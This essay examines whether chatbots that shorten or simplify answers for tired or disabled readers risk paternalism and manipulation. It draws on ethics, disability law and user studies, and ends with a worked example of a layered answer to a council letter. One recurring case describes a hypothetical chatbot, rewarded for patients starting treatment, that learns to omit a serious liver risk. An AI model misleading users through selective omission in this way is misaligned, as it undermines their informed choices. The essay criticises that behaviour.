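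Like the man at the bridge, the woman with the toenail infection doesn't know about the danger. A soft paternalist would tell her about the risk to her liver, so soft paternalism can't justify leaving it out. A hard paternalist could defend the omission, but only by arguing that she is better off taking the tablets whatever she thinks of the risk.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their own goals, from strong paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. The chatbot's user has to decide how much a healthy nail is worth to her compared with a small chance of liver damage, even though a developer might claim that the chatbot is only helping her get what she wants.

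### Is it manipulation?

Manipulation is harder to define. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. In Noggle's own theory, manipulation works by leading someone into a mistake, which may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or giving in against their better judgement.

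By that account, a reply can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true. The chatbot mentions only one side effect, an upset stomach, so the woman may conclude that nothing worse can happen.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on someone's decisions. Influence can be hidden because it undermines an assumption people usually rely on, such as that an answer about side effects will include the serious ones. Manipulation often exploits a weakness, such as exhaustion, and they find it more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses.

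Hidden influence can do harm even when the outcome is good. In one of their examples, you plan an evening of drinking martinis, although you agree you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You decide not to drink, but you would feel manipulated if you found out why your friends had posted the articles.

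Not everyone agrees that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle points out that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though the target almost certainly notices them. That dispute doesn't affect the case of the missing warning, because the woman has no way of noticing that it was left out.

Intent is a bigger problem, because a chatbot may not intend to hide anything. Noggle describes several possible answers, including blaming designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, but they also discuss manipulative practices, meaning strategies that "a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation". That idea is more useful here, because a company that rewards its chatbot whenever a patient starts a treatment should expect the chatbot to learn to leave out risks, even if nobody asked it to.

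Every answer leaves something out, but that doesn't justify every choice of what to leave out, as a developer might argue. Noggle answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

### Four changes to the case

Suppose the woman had asked for two sentences. She would then have consented to losing some detail, and nobody could blame the chatbot for not explaining how the drug works. But she can't have agreed to lose a warning that she didn't know existed. The chatbot didn't need to leave it out either:

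> The tablets work better than the nail paint, but in rare cases they seriously damage the liver. Stop taking them and call a doctor if your skin turns yellow or your urine turns dark.

That reply is 32 words long, seven fewer than the one without the warning. The case would be different if she had said she didn't want to hear about risks. People may decline information, and a chatbot could respect that while mentioning that she will need to know some warning signs before she takes the first tablet.

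If the chatbot only guessed that she was tired, perhaps because she made typing errors at six in the morning, she hasn't consented to anything, and the guess may be wrong. A guess could still justify plainer sentences, or an offer to go through the rest later, because those would do her little harm if she is wide awake, but it can't justify leaving out something she needs.

The omission is worse when it favours one choice. The original reply mentions the main drawback of the paint but not that of the tablets. If it had left out both, the woman would know less, but the reply wouldn't push her towards the tablets. If the company that sells the tablets had arranged the omission and aimed it at tired users, it would clearly be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. The doctor in the Montgomery case had no commercial interest, but she too kept quiet because the information would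 have changed what patients chose, which is a strong reason for giving it.

Putting the warning one tap away helps only if the woman knows it is there. A button labelled "More" gives her no hint of the risk to her liver, whereas "One rare side effect is serious. Tap to read about it" does. Dworkin makes a similar distinction between nudges whose purpose is obvious and those whose purpose may not be. Nudges influence people by presenting their options in a certain way, without removing any. The purpose of a health warning on a cigarette packet is obvious, but students who see fruit at eye level in a cafeteria may not realise that the manager put it there to change what they eat.

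A nudge can still work when people know about it. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option kept its effect even when people learned why the researchers had chosen it. So a chatbot could probably explain why it kept an answer short without making the answer less useful. But many tired people won't tap to see more, so a warning that could save someone's life belongs in the first answer.

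### Should a chatbot adapt unasked?

One position is that chatbots should fit their answers to readers by default, because people learn nothing from an answer they can't understand. The Montgomery ruling gives this some support, since the court also held that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they can't grasp. Waiting for readers to ask for a simpler answer may fail those who most need help, since explaining what you need takes energy, and the participants in Buell's trial rarely asked questions. Giving everyone the same long answer also favours people who like long answers.

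The usual objection is that a chatbot will often guess wrong about how much a user can take in. Even when it guesses right, a user who can't see that the answer was adapted doesn't know whether it is short because there is little to know or because the chatbot predicted that she couldn't cope with more.

Others argue that a chatbot should never adapt its answers unless the user asks, because adapting ranks people. Two neighbours might ask about the same benefit, compare answers, and find that one got the full rules and the other got a cheerful summary. Even if the summary is accurate, the second neighbour has learned that a machine rated her as less capable.

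Research on elderspeak, the simplified, sing-song speech that people sometimes use with older adults, shows why this could matter. Elderspeak has a high pitch, pet names such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you", as in "Are we ready for our bath?" In a 2009 study, Kristine Williams and colleagues analyzed videos of nursing home staff caring for 20 residents with dementia. The estimated probability that a resident would resist care was 55% when staff used elderspeak and 26% when they talked normally. Staff may be more likely to use elderspeak with someone who is already upset, which could explain part of the difference. But in a later trial by Williams's team, residents resisted care less often after training reduced the staff's use of elderspeak.

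Elderspeak also has useful features. In 1999, Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden tested its features separately by giving older adults spoken directions to follow. People did better when the speaker explained more and used fewer nested clauses. Shorter sentences, slower speech and a higher pitch didn't help, and listeners reported more trouble communicating when speakers used them. The results may not carry over to text on a screen, but they suggest that it's possible to keep the simpler grammar and drop the patronising tone.

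That weakens the case against adapting answers without being asked. A good nurse explains things differently to different patients, and few of them feel ranked by it. The objection is strongest when a system secretly labels a person as less able, and much weaker when a chatbot tries simpler wording after someone writes "I don't follow", because it is responding to what the person said about the answer.

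The remaining position is to write plainly for everyone, because most readers gain. This avoids judging anyone, and nobody has to disclose a disability or ask for special treatment. Some evidence supports this position. General readers understood the rewrites in Google's trial slightly better than the originals, and people learned about as much from the three-page COVID-19 guidance as from the seven-page version.

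But no single version of the toenail advice can suit every reader, because their needs conflict. A man with an intellectual disability might need two more sentences: "Your liver is a part of your body that cleans your blood" and "Rare means that it happens to very few people." These would lengthen the two-sentence answer from 32 words to 53, which could be too much for the woman after her night shift. A pharmacist checking the same tablets would need the exact risk and a list of interacting medicines.

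Writing plainly for everyone is still the best starting point, because common words, simple grammar and serious warnings near the top do little harm to any of these readers. But plain writing doesn't determine how long an answer should be or what it should explain. To decide that, a chatbot can follow the user's requests, respond to signs that the user is having trouble, and offer to adjust the answer when it would otherwise have to guess.

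### Supporting a decision without making it

Disability law has dealt with the similar problem of helping someone make a decision without taking it over. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, meaning they can hold rights and make decisions that have legal effect, such as signing a contract. States must give them access to the support they need to use this capacity, with safeguards that respect their will and preferences and protect them from conflicts of interest and undue influence.

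In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making, in which a guardian decides what is in someone's best interests, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences. Some governments disagree. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions as a last resort.

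Article 12 is addressed to states, not chatbots, but its reasoning applies well to the tired patient. Someone who has trouble with a decision should get more help and still make the decision themselves. A chatbot could explain the tablets today and the paint tomorrow, or suggest that she talk to a pharmacist or a friend she trusts. It could also ask whether a healthy nail or avoiding a rare but serious harm matters more to her. If it leaves out the liver damage, it is in effect making a small substitute decision, because it decides for her that the risk isn't worth considering.

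A supporter can also steer someone's choice, for example by asking "You'd rather get this sorted quickly, wouldn't you?" instead of "Which matters more to you?" People who depend on a supporter may find it hard to disagree, which is why the convention mentions undue influence.

### Easy Read and compliance

Even an accessible format can serve either purpose. For *How do Australian mental health services use easy read*, researchers interviewed 49 people at four organisations in New South Wales: two mainstream mental health services, a mental health service specialising in intellectual disability, and a disability advocacy service.

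The mainstream services rarely used Easy Read. When their inpatient wards did, they mostly used it to keep patients calm by telling them about routines and what staff expected. Staff noticed that patients with intellectual disabilities complied more and were less distressed. In services that routinely included people with intellectual disabilities, staff used Easy Read to inform decisions and to plan care with the person.

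Less distress is a real benefit, since a patient who knows what will happen next has less to fear. The compliance is harder to interpret, because some patients may have cooperated because they understood what was going on, and others because the sheet listed what they had to do but nothing they could question or refuse. One staff member warned that patients may well agree to things they don't understand or don't want, and described a "massive power imbalance" between patients and health professionals.

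These are staff impressions, and the study didn't measure compliance. All the service users in the study came from the advocacy service, so the researchers couldn't compare the staff's view with that of patients on the wards. The interviews therefore can't show that Easy Read pressured anyone, but they do show that the people who hand out an accessible document can have quite different ideas of success.

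A hospital that judged a chatbot by how many patients took their medicines would have the same problem. The figure could rise because the chatbot explained the medicines better or because it stopped mentioning their risks. To tell which, the hospital would have to ask patients to name the risks and whether they knew they had a choice.

### Does easy reading lower a reader's guard?

Plain wording could make people too trusting even when nobody means to steer them. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an earlier experiment in which people without expertise read arguments about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Those who read the easier versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less keen to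 consult an expert. According to *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, several other studies have found similar effects.

Some of that extra confidence may be reasonable, because a person who understands an argument can judge it better. But both versions were about the same complex issues, so readers of the easy version needed an expert just as much. The woman with the toenail infection could make the same mistake if a short, clear reply convinced her that she needn't ask a pharmacist, who would have mentioned her liver.

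A chatbot's manner can have a similar effect. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of dealing with a machine, which people tend to think of as mechanical and lacking human judgement. One of the false claims, Liao says in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

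The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. People who choose to click may be warier to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them doubt everything.

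In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. Participants were free to look things up. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how much they trusted chatbots.

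Neither experiment varied how hard the text was to read, and neither was designed to test people with cognitive disabilities. Together with the research on easy texts, they still suggest that readers can check a pleasant, easily read answer less carefully than they should. Making answers harder to read would be a poor solution, since a reader who can't follow a claim can't check it. A chatbot could use plain words without being chatty, state its doubts just as plainly, and make clear when the reader should ask a pharmacist or a doctor.

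### How to tell helping from steering

One test is whether the user would object if they learned what the chatbot left out and why. Dworkin discusses the similar idea that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once they knew about it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. Few people would mind being told, "I left out how the drug works because you asked for a short answer." Many would be angry to hear, "I left out the liver damage because you seemed tired," and almost everyone would be angry if the reason was that fewer people choose the tablets when the chatbot mentions liver damage.

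Asking real users this question is better than imagining their answers, because developers may find it easy to imagine approval. But even real users may judge an influence by its aim or outcome. In experiments that Dworkin cites, people on the left generally approved of nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, and people on the right did the opposite. A patient whose toenail has healed may forgive an omission that she would have resented before she started the tablets. It is therefore better to ask before anyone knows how the treatment will turn out.

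Developers can also swap the facts, so that the paint carries the rare, serious risk instead of the tablets. If the chatbot mentions the paint's risk in 90 out of 100 answers but an equally rare and serious risk from the tablets in only 40, it is favouring the tablets, whatever the reason.

User ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), almost 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard arguments for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction wouldn't fix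 the advice about the tablets, though, because everything in that advice was accurate.

Comparing people's choices would give more direct evidence. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 500 people to get the answer without the warning and 500 to get the answer with it. If 400 people in the first group and 300 in the second choose the tablets, omitting the warning has raised the share choosing them from 60% to 80%. This result alone doesn't prove that the fuller answer is better, since an answer that emphasizes a rare risk could frighten people away from a good treatment. If the developer had asked everyone beforehand what mattered most to them, it could check which answer led more people to choose in line with their priorities.

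## How can users control how much an answer says?

A chatbot that lets people choose how much to read doesn't need to infer a profile of them, and it avoids much of the dispute about autonomy. But choosing takes effort. To shorten an answer, a tired person has to notice that its length is the problem, know that the chatbot can change it, and work out how to ask, all while remembering the original question.

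| Control | What the user has to do | Who is likely to miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words | Describe the answer they want, often again in each conversation | People who can't easily say what is wrong with an answer |
| Saved instruction | Find the settings and predict what they will want later | People who never open the settings, or whose capacity changes from day to day |
| Slider | Pick a level, then compare versions if it doesn't suit them | People who can't tell which level they need without reading several |
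| Switch between original and adapted text | Tap once | People who don't notice the switch |
| Progressive disclosure (the main answer first, with more on request) | Decide whether to open the next part | People who stop early without realising that they need more |

Asking in words is the most flexible option, but even experienced users find it hard. In interviews with eight of them for *Conversations in Space* (2026), many couldn't say what they wanted from a chatbot until the session prompted them to think about it. Seven edited answers by hand instead of asking for a revision. One was scared to request changes to an answer that was 90% right in case the chatbot ruined the parts that were right. Someone who can't get through the text can hardly edit it by hand.

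Buttons let users adjust an answer without having to word a request. In 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, a menu for making an answer shorter, longer or simpler. Users still have to notice that the first answer doesn't suit them, but can then fix it with a tap or two.

A saved instruction takes the most effort at the start and very little afterwards. It might read:

> Give the main point first, in no more than three short sentences. Use common words. Always include deadlines, warnings and exceptions, even if that makes the answer longer. Then tell me what else I can ask about.

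A relative or support worker could help to write this instruction, if the user agrees. The instruction will need checking when the developer changes the model. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI suggested developers revisit prompts such as "be concise", because its new model already wrote more concisely by default. An instruction that trimmed a wordy model's padding could make a concise model leave out something useful.

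Progressive disclosure takes the least effort at the start because the user only has to read a short answer. *Keep chatbot messages as short as possible*, guidance from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, suggests adding a "tell me more" button or a link to a detailed article. But people may not open the rest. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which designed warnings about manipulative chatbot messages, found that people engaged most with labels placed directly in the conversation and less with anything that took more effort to reach. The designers therefore made one warning mandatory and left the further explanations optional. An answer about medicines or money could also show a mandatory warning and let the user choose whether to read more.

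Very short answers also leave more of the work to the user. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) had people do a writing task with chatbots that were awkward to use in different ways, including one limited to single-sentence replies. Users of that version often broke the task into smaller requests. They were later 38 percentage points better than users of ordinary ChatGPT (95% interval 17 to 59) at picking out the sentence they had written from a set of others. The extra involvement may have helped them remember, which would be good for a student, but someone in pain who wants to know whether to call a doctor should be able to find out with a single request.

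### A switch between two versions

Adapt AI, a 2026 research project, tested two chatbot prototypes with people who find long text hard. One broke each answer into chunks and let people switch back to the original. The other used progressive disclosure, showing a short answer that people could expand. Both prototypes changed how answers appeared on the screen without changing the model.

The project page *Restructuring AI responses for people who can't read long things* describes interviews with ten people. The researchers selected them with a 12-item questionnaire about attention, working memory, planning and visual processing, and did not require a diagnosis. Each person worked through realistic tasks with both prototypes in a session of 45 to 60 minutes.

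Seven of the ten called the tool an accessibility intervention without prompting. They compared it to other accessibility tools, which suggests they saw it as necessary for using a chatbot rather than a matter of taste. Seven preferred the adapted view for tasks with steps or comparisons, such as a study plan, but nine wanted access to the original for writing, research or anything they would copy elsewhere.

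Those last two results are a good argument against a single permanent setting. The same person wanted different versions for different tasks, so a profile that recorded "prefers short answers" would often have been wrong even if her capacity never changed. The researchers suggest that future systems could infer the type of task and adjust the presentation to it. Guessing the task is safer than guessing the user's abilities, because the request usually shows whether someone wants a plan or a paragraph to paste into an essay.

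All ten participants were students or staff at a university, so the interviews can't show how the switch would work for people with intellectual disabilities, dementia or low literacy. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions of the prototypes but didn't test how much they understood. As in the Easy Read studies, people may value a format that improves their comprehension only a little.

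### Can a model fill a slider?

A slider gives users more choice than a switch only if the model can write versions that really differ. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) first tested a slider with 16 people, nearly all with a background in science or technology. Each person explored one unfamiliar scientific topic with an ordinary chatbot and another with a chatbot whose answers had a slider. The slider ran from 1 (simplest) to 5 and started at 3. Moving it highlighted the sentences that changed.

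Thirteen of the 16 participants liked the flexibility, and 13 found the ordinary chatbot inconsistent, sometimes giving too much information or jargon and sometimes too little. Seven typed the level they wanted into the ordinary chatbot, including four who had not yet seen the slider. When people moved towards simpler text, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. Ten said the levels needed to be more distinct.

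To find out whether other models could do better, Panigrahi and August took 98 scientific questions with answers written by experts. They asked each model to rewrite every answer for five readers, from a college student to a senior researcher, and measured three things:

- jargon, as the percentage of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones
- information, as the number of separate facts that GPT-4.1 found in the text
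- length, in characters.

A model succeeded on a measure if the measure rose at all four steps from the simplest version to the most complex. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model succeeded. The last column comes from a repeat of the test with a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three | All three, child to expert |
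|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% | 16% |

The models reliably made each version longer than the last, but they often failed to increase the amount of jargon or the number of facts at every step. That makes a slider confusing, since someone who moves it down one notch for less jargon may get more.

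The test is strict because a model must get all four steps between the five levels right, so users might find the models better than their scores. A model that got each step right 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). With three levels there are only two steps, and the same model would succeed 64% of the time. The simplest version was the most distinct. Jargon rose between the first and second levels for 88% to 100% of questions, depending on the model, but between the fourth and fifth for only 28% to 77%. A slider with three well-separated levels would therefore probably work better than one with five, and a tired person would have fewer versions to compare.

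These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A bigger concern is that the test counts a simple version as a success if it contains fewer facts, whether the missing fact is a historical detail or a deadline. The slider also ties difficulty to length, so users can't ask for a text that is both advanced and short. A second slider would solve that but double the number of decisions users have to make.

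### Do models obey requests for a certain length?

Users can ask for a specific length, and models mostly comply when that length is short. The 2025 benchmark LIFEBench asked 26 models for texts of between 16 and 8,192 words. Most followed the shorter limits reasonably well but did much worse once the requested length passed a certain point. The models that topped the benchmark are now more than a year old. The people who most need control over length usually want about 50 words, so getting models to follow a length limit is unlikely to be their main problem.

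A model can obey a length limit and still write a poor answer. The dense soup answer from the first section would satisfy a request for three sentences, and so would three sentences of 40 words each. The limit also doesn't specify what to cut. Asking for a structure is safer than asking for a number of words alone. For example, a user can ask for the main point first, then every deadline and warning in short sentences.

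### Why the default matters most

These controls only help people who find them and have the energy to use them. Suppose 1,000 people struggle with long answers and 100 of them find the setting that shortens answers. A clearer menu that doubled this number would help another 100 people, while a better default would reach all 900 who didn't find the setting. Those 900 would probably include many of the people with the least capacity to spare, because learning how a tool works also takes working memory.

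The default length also determines who has to ask for a change. If answers start long, the people who find reading hardest have to ask for less. With a short default, people who want detail have to tap a button, which is easy for most of them. But beginners may need an explanation and not know to open it, so the first part should be enough to act on.

Some evidence suggests that current defaults annoy users in general. UX Tigers, usability expert Jakob Nielsen's website, describes UXBench, a benchmark of 26 models in which "verbosity and redundancy" was the largest category of failure and accounted for over 34% of bad experiences. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is across all conversations, or how many of these users had trouble understanding the answers.

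### What developers offer and what they ask of their models

The main chatbots give users more control over style and tone than over how hard an answer is to read. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* described a Personalization menu where ChatGPT users could choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. None of those settings lets users specify how much they can take in, though they can write that themselves in ChatGPT's custom instructions. Anthropic added preset styles to Claude in 2024, including a concise one and an explanatory one. These are closer to a control over length, but a concise answer can still use difficult words.

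OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The length guideline in OpenAI (2025) favoured longer answers because they were informative and gave the user something ready to use, but shorter ones because models have output limits and redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. The reader's capacity wasn't among the reasons. Another guideline was to avoid condescension and over-explaining. For spoken conversations, OpenAI wanted something close to progressive disclosure. When there were many possible suggestions, the model should give a short overview and ask whether the user wanted more. The example of a bad answer was a long list of tips for a birthday party, labelled "Overloads user with detail", though the same list could also overload someone reading it.

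In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should instead adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) explains that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can therefore choose a different default length for its customers.

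A style that adapts to preferences depends on how the model learns them, and the new Spec has rules about this. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, lists several that bear on length:

- The model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says that it is one.
- It should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred.
- An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
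- Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about how it used their information fully and correctly.

These rules deal with some of the problems of stored profiles. If a woman asks for two sentences after a night shift, the model shouldn't shorten its answers for the rest of the week. If she asks for the full rules, she should get them, even if the model has inferred that she likes short answers.

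The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may raise something the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will choose as a choice the user has made. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and generally likes the document, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding how much to tell an exhausted person about a complicated decision is one of those hard cases. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the rules are better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what users get.

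Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on general principles. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to meet users' unstated standards, and to respect people's right to make their own decisions. It discourages caveats that lengthen an answer without helping anyone. But it also wants Claude to share relevant information by default, and it considers it deceptive to create a false impression through selective framing. A brief answer about the toenail tablets could leave out how the drug works and still meet that standard, but it would fall short if an upset stomach were the only side effect it mentioned.

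### One letter in three layers

Suppose a man pastes this invented letter from his council into a chatbot and asks what he has to do:

> Your Housing Support award ends on 30 June. To be considered for renewal, you must return the enclosed form HS2, with bank statements for March and April and a copy of your tenancy agreement, so that they reach this office by 12 June. If they arrive later, your payments will stop on 30 June unless you show good cause for the delay. If you disagree with our decision, you may appeal within one month of the date of the decision letter. Northfield Advice Centre offers free help with renewals and appeals on 555 0142.

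The first layer is the answer he sees without doing anything else:

> Your Housing Support ends on 30 June. To apply to renew it, get these to the council by 12 June:
>
> - form HS2
> - bank statements for March and April
> - a copy of your tenancy agreement
>
> If you disagree with the decision, you have one month to appeal. For free help, call Northfield Advice Centre on 555 0142.

Below it are two buttons, "Show me the steps, and what happens if I'm late" and "Show me the whole letter with notes". The first button opens the second layer:

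> 1. Fill in form HS2. It came with the letter.
> 2. Find your bank statements for March and April.
> 3. Copy your tenancy agreement, which is the contract for the home you rent. Keep the original.
> 4. Get all of these to the council by 12 June. If you post them, allow time for them to arrive.
> 5. Wait for the decision letter. If you disagree with the decision, you can appeal within one month of the date on that letter.
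>
> If your papers arrive late, your payments will stop on 30 June unless you show the council a good reason. Northfield Advice Centre offers free help with the form or an appeal. Call 555 0142.

The third layer is the full text of the letter, followed by notes on its harder phrases:

> - **"Considered for renewal":** The council will decide whether to keep paying you. Sending the form does not guarantee that it will.
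> - **"To reach this office":** Your papers must arrive by 12 June. Posting them that day would be too late.
> - **"Good cause":** This means a reason for being late that the council accepts. The letter gives no examples, but the council or the advice centre may be able to.
> - **"Within one month of the date of the decision letter":** The month starts on the date printed on that letter, not on the day you open it.

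The letter has 99 words, the first layer has 56, and the second has 114. The second layer is longer than the letter but easier to follow, because it deals with one action at a time and explains what a tenancy agreement is. Someone who stops after the first layer still knows what to send and by when.

The first layer leaves out the exception for people with a good reason to be late. That is reasonable in May, when the man still has time and the button shows him where to find the exception. If he asks on 14 June, the exception is the most important thing in the letter and should come first. The chatbot can work this out from the date without guessing about his abilities.

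### Checking that nothing important is missing

Every layer of this answer must contain the deadline, what to send, the right to appeal and where to get help. It is best to write that list from the letter before anyone writes the layers, since a finished summary can make a missing item easy to overlook. Each item also needs a standard, because a layer can mention the subject and still get it wrong:

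| Item | Wording that passes | Wording that fails | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Get these to the council by 12 June" | "Post these by 12 June" | The papers arrive late. |
| What to send | The form, statements for both months and a copy of the agreement | "Send the form and your tenancy agreement" | He forgets the statements and posts his only agreement. |
| Right to appeal | "You have one month to appeal" | "Contact the council if you are unhappy" | He complains by phone and misses the time limit. |
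| Where to get help | The centre's name and number, and that it is free | "Help is available" | He doesn't know whom to call. |

The checker then marks the words in each layer that meet each standard. If no words meet a standard, the layer fails. Next, the checker looks in the letter for the basis of every statement in the layer, which catches additions such as an invented email address. "Keep the original" isn't in the letter either, but it can stay because it follows from the request for a copy.

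A simple program can check that an answer includes "12 June" and the phone number, but it would accept the mistaken instruction "Post these by 12 June" because the date is there. A second AI model could catch that mistake, especially if it has to quote the words that meet each standard. If a council sends the same layers to thousands of people, a person should check them too. A man reading his letter alone can't check everything, but he can ask the chatbot to quote the sentence that gives the deadline, then compare it with the letter.

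### Testing the answer with the people it is for

Those checks show only whether the information is there. To find out whether people can use it, a developer would have to test the layers with people who have intellectual disabilities, aphasia, ADHD, an illness that causes fatigue, or low literacy, and report each group's results separately. The developer should also pay some people from these groups to help plan the test.

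The test could compare the layered answer with the chatbot's ordinary answer. Each person would use both, with a different letter each time so that they couldn't rely on memory, and the team would vary which letter and which kind of answer came first. Comparing each person's two scores reduces the number of people needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people who use both versions are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, instead of the 64 per version calculated earlier. The team would need 34 people from each group.

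People should answer comprehension questions with the text in front of them, as they would at home, and hear the questions read aloud if they wish. Asking "Would it be all right to post the form on 12 June?" tests whether someone has understood the deadline, whereas "When is the deadline?" only requires them to find a date.

To test whether a person can act on an answer, the researcher hands them a folder with the form, bank statements from January to April, and a tenancy agreement with a photocopy. The person puts what they would send into an envelope and marks on a calendar the day they would post it. This measures what matters more directly than a quiz, since someone may answer every question correctly and still send bank statements for the wrong months.

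To measure effort, the team asks people after each letter how tiring it was and, as MITRE recommends, whether any message was too long. The team also records how long people took, which buttons they pressed and whether they gave up. For people whose capacity varies, the team should repeat the test at a bad time of day, because that is when they most need an answer they can manage.

Readers may not answer honestly if asked "Was this patronising?", since people often avoid criticising a researcher's work, and some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. It is better to show them both versions, ask which one sounds more like it was written for an adult, and then ask them to point to any words they dislike. Someone who didn't write the answers should ask these questions.

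The results may conflict. Suppose 28 of 34 people fill the envelope correctly with the layered answer and 20 do with the ordinary one, but nine find the layered answer patronising. The developer should keep the layers, rewrite the words those nine people pointed to, and test again.

The test should also show whether people can find the controls. The team could tell half the participants about the buttons and leave the other half to discover them. If 30 of the 34 people told about the buttons open the second layer but only 12 of the other 34 do, most users at home will see only the first layer. The developer should then judge the design by how well people manage with that layer alone.
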